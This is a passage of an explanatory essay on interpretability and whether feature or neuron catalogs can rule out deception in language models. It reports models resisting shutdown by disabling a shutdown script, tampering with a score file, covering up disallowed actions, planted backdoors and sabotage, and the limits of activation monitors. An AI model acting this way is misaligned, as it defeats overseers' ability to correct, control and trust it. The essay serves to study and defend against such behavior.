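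In another version, the program uses poor tactics for controlling the center of the board. Good opponents exploit these tactics until only the queen can protect the program's knights. The program and its opponents together then produce the early queen move, and Cummins remarks that the goal is really the opponent's.

A language model could mislead people in a similar way. During training, human raters might separately reward it for leaving out tedious caveats, matching the user's confidence and softening bad news. Together these habits could mislead users, even though no part of the model represents misleading them. The result might also depend on the users, for instance on how often they ask follow-up questions.

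Inspecting the model might be insufficient, as a comparison from Cummins shows. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right" can lead someone to his house without stating where it is. Someone with two sets of precise directions might have to follow them or consult a map to tell whether they lead to the same house. An auditor with a complete description of a model but no account of its users would have a similar problem.

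Some people would say that a model deceives only if it explicitly represents an intention to deceive. That definition makes tacit deception impossible and the inference safer, but the auditor would have ruled out only one way of misleading people. Smith draws on another of Dennett's ideas, the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. These predictions can be good even if no internal state represents the goal.

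To infer from a catalog that a model does not deceive, an auditor would need to show that the deception in question requires a particular kind of state, such as a representation of the false belief the model is trying to create. The auditor would also need to know how the other features combine, to rule out deception built from individually harmless features. A catalog cannot establish the first point, because an auditor who finds no such state cannot tell whether the model does not deceive or deceives without that state.

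### Reasons to expect explicit deception

Language models do represent many abstract concepts explicitly. Besides Templeton and colleagues' latents for lying and power-seeking, researchers have found a direction that helps control whether a model refuses a request. Storing information this way is useful because later layers can easily base decisions on a direction. Smith accepts these findings as support for the weak claim. But the refusal direction, like the variable that records AlphaZero's choice of move, represents a decision and not the reasons for it.

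A reader of the essay offered some evidence on the other side. The reader had helped run a large test of steering, which worked poorly for many concepts. The reader took this as a sign that models do not represent those concepts as directions, but called the conclusion far from rigorous. Steering can also fail because researchers chose the wrong direction.

Successful probes would be better evidence that deception is explicit, since they would show that a model's activations differ when it lies. But researchers can train and test a probe only on lies they know how to stage and label, and their examples might never include deception that arises from many small habits.

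A stronger reply is that planning toward a goal may require explicit states. Cummins compares an expert and a novice who repair appliances. When an appliance does not start, the expert follows a rule to check whether it is plugged in. The novice believes that an unplugged appliance will not start, and has to work out what to do from that belief. The novice is slower, but could use the same belief to stop a dangerous machine by unplugging it. A system that merely executes a rule cannot reason with it in this way or check it against evidence.

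Flexible deception seems to need the novice's kind of knowledge. A model that chose whom to deceive, kept its story consistent and adapted to suspicion would probably have to track the truth, the other person's beliefs and its own aim. Dennett's essay gives the reply some support, since it describes how explicit representations might replace built-in routines as a system has to handle more complexity.

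This is a good reason to expect explicit states in the most alarming cases, where a model schemes for a long time in unfamiliar circumstances. It applies less to deception in situations that came up often in training, because training might turn a strategy that once required reasoning into habits, just as experts no longer have to reason about plugs. Explicit states also need not include the whole plan. For example, a chess program can represent every position it considers without having a state that contains the reasons for its move.

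Tacit behavior might also be visible in a model's circuits. An engineer can check that a calculator adds correctly by inspecting its circuitry, without finding a stored rule of addition. Smith suggests that circuits may come first in explaining a network, and that features are a residue they sometimes leave. If so, an auditor would have to start from what the network does and work back to its parts, and a list of features would be of limited help. If the misleading effect depends on how users respond, the auditor would have to study those users too.

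The strong claim is difficult to test directly. Smith thinks it implies a fixed set of true features that a large, well-tuned SAE should eventually converge on, but he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. One reader pointed out that existing methods cannot distinguish a network for which the strong claim is false from one for which it is true but whose features nobody can interpret. An auditor could not safely rely on the catalog in either case.

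Smith still thinks the search for features is worthwhile. He distinguishes proofs that something exists from exhaustive guarantees, and his objections apply to the guarantees. Networks represent many interesting things explicitly, so looking for those representations may be a useful way to find examples of worrying behavior, even if some directions have no readable meaning and some of the model's knowledge is tacit.

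## The case for safety work without a complete catalog

Researchers who doubt that a catalog could support a guarantee can still study a model's internals to answer narrower safety questions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Smith co-wrote, recommends this approach and reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

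### Why DeepMind's team changed course

The team had aimed for a deep, general understanding of networks and hoped that safety benefits would follow. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which seemed a possible way to make any activation readable. It measured progress by how well a model performed when an SAE's reconstructions replaced its real activations. Newer designs scored better, but a perfect score seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a given purpose. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks, where they often did worse than simpler methods but were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

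Other obstacles had little to do with SAEs. Because networks often compensate for a missing part, ablation can understate what that part did. Models also increasingly work by sampling long stretches of text and calling outside tools, and an explanation of how a model computes one token covers very little of that process. Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that training models to be easier to interpret would become cheap enough for the most capable ones.

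The team suspects that a network has some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind its behavior, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability has mostly succeeded with the legible part. The team is willing to ignore the tail or just limit its influence. That makes sense for explaining why a model usually does something, but a guarantee would have to cover the tail too.

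By 2025, models sometimes recognized tests, exploited flaws in how developers scored them, or showed hints of scheming, so researchers could study behaviors that had previously been mostly hypothetical. Researchers had also become better at planting such behaviors in test models. The team considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several and thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, but it doesn't say that the goal is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

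### Choosing problems and measuring progress

Nanda describes choosing a problem as a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might contribute to a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It keeps the problems that seem essential to that outcome, then those for which interpretability researchers have an advantage, and finally those it can study on existing models.

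The team calls the goal it cares about a "North Star". Because the goal usually concerns future systems, the team also picks a proxy task, which is a task on current models with a measurable result. These are some of its examples:

| Goal for future systems | Proxy task on current models |
|---|---|
| Identify hidden goals | Plant a goal in a model and see whether investigators who don't know it can find it |
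| Detect deception | Detect lies in natural settings, such as when a model answers questions about tests it faked |
| Control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue | Put the cue in every training example and keep the model from learning it, without changing the data |

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, two researchers supervised by the team, worked on the misleading cue. After several methods failed, they found the directions in activation space that corresponded to the unwanted concepts and removed them during training. They could tell whether this worked from the trained model's behavior, without a list of everything else the model represented.

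Some projects start from curiosity instead. The team then sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which it must look for a task that tests what it thinks it has found. Nanda and colleagues want the result to make sense without interpretability jargon. For example, researchers might steer a model with a direction made from test-related prompts and find that this changes how often it blackmails someone. Nanda and colleagues count that as stronger evidence than finding a latent that affects the model and seeing that the passages that activate it most suggest awareness of being tested.

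The team also tries the simplest method first, even if it does not involve the model's internals. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved math problems at a computer's command line. The researchers warned it that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script to prevent this, even when they explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

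This answer was useful, but it covered only one model in one setting. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's team could not investigate because those models are closed to outsiders. It could only guess that coding models tend to pursue anything that looks like a coding puzzle.

A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test set full of such admissions and still miss a model that lies strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy might diverge from the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the statement, objects that they do not explain when or how to do this, or who should. The objection is serious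 because scores on a proxy can keep rising after it stops tracking the goal, much as reconstruction scores did in 2024.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had also aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, including work on how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations.

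One reason for the change is that developers may be losing their easiest way to monitor models, which is to read the reasoning they write down. DeepMind's shutdown study worked because Gemini wrote down the relevant reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more reasoning happens only in the activations, monitors will have to read them.

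The other main reason is that there are now incidents to explain. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model represented when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. These questions are about particular events, so investigators can make progress on them without a full account of the model.

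Lindsey reports that fully accounting for a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe one difficulty that would remain even with a perfect set of features. Features influence one another through a shared space with relatively few dimensions, so the connections between them overlap. Two features that never occur together can therefore appear strongly connected. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between features went unused over millions of tokens. An auditor who assumed that every connection was used would find circuits that the model never uses.

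Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced one of these tools, the Jacobian lens. The lens turns an activation from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words. A language model normally produces words only at the end, where it multiplies the last layer's activation by an output matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Activations in earlier layers are in a different form, so multiplying them by W often gives nonsense. The lens first estimates how they would affect the last layer, then multiplies the result by W.

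Let h be an activation at some layer, and let z be the last layer's activation for the same token or a later one. If researchers change h by a small amount δ, then z changes by approximately

(∂z/∂h) δ

The matrix ∂z/∂h is called the Jacobian. It contains the rate at which each number in z changes with each number in h, and it depends on the text. The researchers average it over many pairs of token positions in a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation, they compute

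scores = W · norm(J h)

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that such an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt would also reflect how the model happens to use a concept in that prompt.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes Claude completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the computation. When researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that it was using the direction identified with the lens.

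The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it contains a kind of dictionary. But a catalog is supposed to cover everything the model can ever represent, and the lens shows only part of what the model is representing at a given point. It has no direct entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name. Its word lists also have no grammar, so "user" and "deceive" would not show who is deceiving whom. Natural language autoencoders, another recent tool, produce whole sentences. The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions corrupt the average, and built a version that gives those positions less weight and filters out spurious words.

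Auditors can use the lens without solving these problems if they treat its output as a lead. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system it was assigned. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. The file already proved the tampering, so the reading was mainly useful as evidence that the model represented its actions as manipulation. In another case, researchers had trained a model to sabotage code. When it answered ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers, even when the code looked unremarkable. The lens showed nothing similar in the unmodified model. That comparison makes the second case stronger evidence, though the researchers knew in advance what they had planted. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic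 commissioned, expects the lens to be useful in limited ways, such as generating hypotheses about odd behavior during audits.

### The objection from unexamined cases

A defender of the catalog would object that these tools find only what appears in the cases someone examines. If a model deceives people only when given a secret phrase, and no auditor types that phrase, there is no deception for the lens to detect. Investigating one incident also provides little evidence about what the model might do in another.

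A monitor that runs while people use the model partly addresses this problem, because it examines the inputs that actually occur, including the secret phrase if someone types it. But it has to be very accurate. In the earlier example, a model answers a billion prompts a day and lies in 3,000 of its answers. A monitor that caught 90 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest answers would miss 300 lies a day and raise about ten million false alarms, so only about one flagged answer in 3,700 would be a lie.

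The monitor could also miss deception on an input it does examine. Anthropic estimates that the representations the lens picks out make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these representations. Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. Its use of the language had bypassed the altered representations. If training can make misleading people a habit, as Smith's argument about tacit representation allows, that habit might also bypass the representations the lens picks out.

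Pragmatic researchers agree that a guarantee would be better, but think nobody can provide one. Neel Nanda said in a 2025 podcast interview, excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he saw no realistic world in which researchers understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. DeepMind's team thinks AGI might arrive within two to five years, and particularly values work that would help if it does. Developers will release models in the meantime, and even an unreliable tool can help them if it catches problems that other methods miss.

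This is a good argument about what to do now, but it does not rule out a guarantee in the future. One commenter on DeepMind's statement worried that judging research by its expected benefits steers people away from fundamental discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues partly accept the worry and want some researchers to keep following their curiosity, although they disagree among themselves about how many.

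Researchers who do safety work without a complete catalog accept that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on complete reverse-engineering. An auditor who takes this approach can't claim that a model will never deceive people. The auditor also can't measure how much of the model remains unexamined, because without a complete list there is no total to compare the findings with. The auditor can report which cases the tools covered, what they found, and how often the same tools detect deception that researchers have planted. That detection rate may be too optimistic, since planted deception could be easier to find than deception that arises on its own.

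## The case for cataloging neurons instead

A model's neurons are easy to count, unlike its features. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons in each, or 442,368 in total. Researchers moved from neurons to learned dictionaries because most neurons seemed unreadable, but in 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. If they are right, auditors can have a complete list of readable parts without training a sparse autoencoder. They could then test almost directly how much a complete list contributes to a safety claim.

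### A list without gaps

These neurons sit in the model's MLP blocks (short for "multilayer perceptron"), which alternate with attention heads. Both kinds of component read the activation and add something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In most current language models, a neuron reads an activation x with two lists of learned weights, g and u, and computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

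SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate: when g · x is strongly negative, the neuron does almost nothing. The neuron then adds a times its own fixed direction w to the residual stream. A block with m neurons therefore adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

An SAE's decoder computes a similar sum, but the sum over neurons is the model's own calculation, so it leaves no unexplained variance. Researchers also don't have to choose a dictionary size or λ. Because u · x can be negative, a neuron can subtract w as well as add it, and researchers often describe these two "poles" separately.

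Fully labeled lists of neurons have existed since 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues then published machine-written descriptions of every neuron in the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). On automated metrics, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. By November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community (Neuronpedia, *The Residual Stream*, 2026). But such a list is useful only if a short label can capture what a neuron does, and most researchers doubted that it could.

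### Rereading the evidence for superposition

The broadest argument for cataloging neurons instead of features comes from Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread that evidence.

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

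Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which had also seemed to be evidence for superposition. Cammarata blames the difficulty on flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

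Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, which predicts that the smallest versions would be the hardest to interpret.

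Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those, as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the two were unrelated. The progression makes sense in hindsight, but an auditor who knew only about "iy" would have been unlikely to predict "do it yourself".

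Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, thinks recursive generalization is a good pattern to look for but finds the evidence against superposition less convincing. Many of the essay's experiments shrink a layer to as few as ten neurons. Heimersheim points out that superposition only works well with large numbers of neurons, so its absence from such small layers is little evidence about layers of realistic size.

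There is also contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The neurons gave explanations that were harder for people to understand and reflected the network's function less accurately. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has architectural flaws of its own. But if the readability of neurons depends on the architecture, auditors would have to recheck it for each new design.

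### From image models to language models

Early results for language models were discouraging. In Bricken and colleagues' small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI's GPT-2 project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, by contrast, about 90 percent of neuron poles seem to have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

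Cammarata warns against treating these percentages as precise, since they depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs until closer study showed that it often fires when "boat" is about to come next, a pattern the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

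In November, Goodfire published more careful measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert activations on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

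Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by giving them to a judge model, which distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they undid 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could repair. The descriptions also helped a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. These results are strong evidence that the descriptions capture something real about when neurons fire, although random text is easier to tell apart than a passage on a closely related subject would be.

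The 2.9 percent rise in loss is an average, which matters for a guarantee because the activations that the researchers removed could still be essential in rare cases. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. If the original loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058. Spread evenly across tokens, that rise would lower the probability of each correct token by about 6 percent. But the average would rise just as much if the probability fell by a factor of about 330 for one token in 100 and stayed the same for the rest.

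inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim of sparsity on 23 open models. Goodfire had left one expert that is always active out of its cuts. With that expert included, the same model needed about 12 percent of its active neurons to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. At ten seconds per description, reading the larger set would take more than a month without breaks, and it would cover a single token.

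Explaining a particular behavior may take far fewer neurons than a complete catalog would contain. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and that a circuit of about 100 neurons can be enough to control a behavior. An auditor can look for the circuit behind a specific behavior, but has no specific behavior to start from when trying to rule out every harmful one.

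### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of a neuron cover what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written under Anthropic's Fellows Program, instead describes what the neuron adds to the model's computation. Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron as a steering vector with a gate. The context determines how strongly the neuron fires, but the direction it adds stays the same apart from its sign. They use the Jacobian lens to translate this direction into words the model becomes more likely to output.

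One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of the Gospel writer John, and it adds "John" in both cases. Without knowing what it adds, one could take it for a mixture of computing and religion. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John", so someone searching the labels for that name would miss it.

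Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still follow how the model recalled it.

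In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a given concept based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words they make more likely. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

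A developer who has good labeled examples of a known danger would usually do better to train a classifier. Neurons have an advantage when no such examples exist, because an auditor can use them to build a detector as soon as someone thinks of a concept. But someone still has to think of the concept, or read through the list of neurons hoping to notice something unexpected.

### Hidden behaviors and hidden knowledge

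Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for behaviors that researchers had planted in models through further training, or finetuning. Some models had backdoors, behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in each finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so descriptions of the original model should remain useful after finetuning.

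The comparison helped an auditor find the planted behaviors, and some of the methods worked from the weights alone. This partly answers the objection about a secret phrase that no auditor types, since a change can be visible in the weights even if nobody triggers the behavior. But the comparison needs an earlier version of the model without the behavior. If a model learned to deceive during its original training, comparing it with a finetuned version would not isolate the deception.

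The unlearning experiments test a claim that resembles a safety guarantee. Developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and they usually judge its success by how badly the model then answers questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap, whose results appear in the Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026), studied public models after unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

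That result came from a better behavioral test, and the neurons helped explain it. Each of the models studied had about 460,000 neurons. In several of them, restoring a few dozen to their earlier state was enough to return some suppressed answers to first place. Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which unlearning hid the knowledge:

- Some methods created something like a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger. When the model read such text, its internal computation became scrambled. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way.
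- Four other methods blocked the answer near the end of the network, after earlier layers had apparently worked it out. They did this by raising the activations of neurons that fire on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one direction. When the researchers removed this shift, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

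These experiments show that the affected models still have the knowledge, but they don't show that the other nine have lost it. Unlearning may have hidden it in a way that this test does not detect. According to 新智元, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had already shown in 2024 how hard it is to rule out hidden knowledge. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on other facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its original level.

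### What remains after the list is complete

For MLP neurons, one premise of the argument for a guarantee holds exactly, because the catalog lists all of them. The premise that every entry is correct is much harder to establish. The "John" neuron shows that a label can describe when a neuron fires but omit what it does. Heimersheim worries that the passages that activate a neuron most strongly suggest a plausible but incomplete explanation. In a later paper, Tigges and colleagues partly address this worry by showing that weak activations matter little on average. But they also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and they describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A harmful role could be just as rare, and a description based on a neuron's usual behavior could easily omit it.

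Descriptions also depend on the texts that researchers use to produce and test them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still predict what neurons do on jailbreaks, gibberish, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An auditor would need to know this, because people who want to misuse a model will look for inputs that its developers did not study.

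Even if every description were correct on every input, auditors would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Heimersheim argues that language models seem to perform more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, so he expects them to be spread across neurons in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but thinks that superposition in the neurons too would cause too much interference.

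Combinations of readable neurons might explain how a model can know more facts than it has neurons. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose five neurons from a thousand. Interference would make most of these combinations unusable, but a tiny fraction would be enough to store many facts. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a fact involves many related neurons fits this explanation. If so, a complete list of neurons would not show what the model knows, because the facts would be stored in combinations of neurons.

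*Neuron Persona Library* tested each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons individually, pushing its activation up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In about 4 percent of the replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The pushes were between 0.5 and 1.25 times as large as a typical activation in the same layer, so the results show what the model can do in extreme conditions, not what the neurons normally do. Testing every pair of neurons the same way would take about 390 billion replies for this one question.

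Auditors cannot safely skip those tests by adding up the effects of single neurons. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors that each made a model perform a particular task. Their sum made the model perform an unrelated task. Another vector made the model perform a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so a model's own neurons may rarely behave this way. But the experiments show that knowing what two directions do separately is not enough to predict what they do together.

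A list of neurons also leaves out attention. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 129 questions, each with two possible answers. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. Features for harm and refusal interacted inside the attention heads and kept them from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. MLP neurons may help produce these features, but the list does not include the interaction that makes the model withhold the answer. To claim that a model never withholds answers from its users, an auditor would have to account for such interactions between every pair of positions in a text.

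## Can a feature catalog be complete?

The researchers who sequenced the human genome could tell how much was missing. Each chromosome is a single molecule with recognizable ends, so an unread stretch appears as a gap between two known ones, and researchers can count the gaps. The public sequencing consortium's 2001 draft had about 150,000 gaps. In April 2003 the consortium announced that it had finished, although several hundred gaps remained and some highly repetitive regions were still largely unread. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a gapless sequence of every chromosome except the Y, which followed in 2023.

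The list of human genes is less settled than the genome sequence. The 2001 draft sequence came with an estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 protein-coding genes. By 2004 the estimate was 20,000 to 25,000, and current catalogs list roughly 20,000. Even with a finished sequence, biologists need evidence of what a cell makes from a stretch of DNA, and they have to decide what counts as a gene.

A language model's weights are like a finished genome sequence, since they are a finite list of numbers in a file. Its features are more like genes, because researchers must decide what counts as a feature before they can identify any in the weights. A missing feature also leaves no gap at a known position, so researchers need other ways to estimate what a catalog lacks.

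### What Anthropic's dictionaries covered

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet tried several. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65 percent of the variance. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they did not fire once on a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2 percent in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents. (A working latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably look dead too.)

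The researchers also checked whether the dictionaries had latents for items the model could name. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described those latents, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the item. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

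Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. The researchers checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have the same chance.

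That would be about 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues reasoned that the data might have to grow in proportion to the latents. If so, training would take about 7,000 times as much compute, and the dictionary would still cover only one layer. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features.

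The rule is a particular problem for rare dangers, such as a secret trigger phrase. If the phrase never appears in the SAE's training text, its frequency is zero, and under the rule no dictionary would be large enough. Adding more text about dangerous subjects might help, although Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the rule depends on the SAE's training text or the model's, because the two were so similar. But someone would have to know which subjects to add, and a complete catalog was supposed to remove the need to guess.

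The boroughs may be missing because the dictionary was too small or because the model has no separate features for them, and the borough test cannot distinguish these explanations. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can identify something by combining more general features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. If Smith is right that a model may not need a separate direction for every fact, a larger dictionary that gave every borough a latent might include entries for things the model does not represent separately.

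### Larger dictionaries and better reconstructions

Two other projects from 2024 reached a similar scale. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers trained 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection has about 30 million. Gemma Scope consists of many SAEs for different parts of the Gemma 2 models. According to its release notes, many of the latents probably overlap, so the total can't be taken as a count of distinct features.

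Much of the research since then has used smaller dictionaries. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably than the smaller one when both had the same number of active latents. The researchers suggest that the extra latents may have broken stable features into less consistent pieces.

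Reconstruction can improve a great deal without a larger dictionary when more latents fire at once. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Safe-SAIL* how this affects rare safety concepts. They trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using text about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. Each SAE could use only a fixed number of latents at a time. They then looked for latents that fired on text about a dangerous subject but not on a matched version without that subject, and had a language model describe those latents.

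| Latents active at once | Reconstruction error | Rise in the model's loss | Safety-related latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 0.1241 | 366 |
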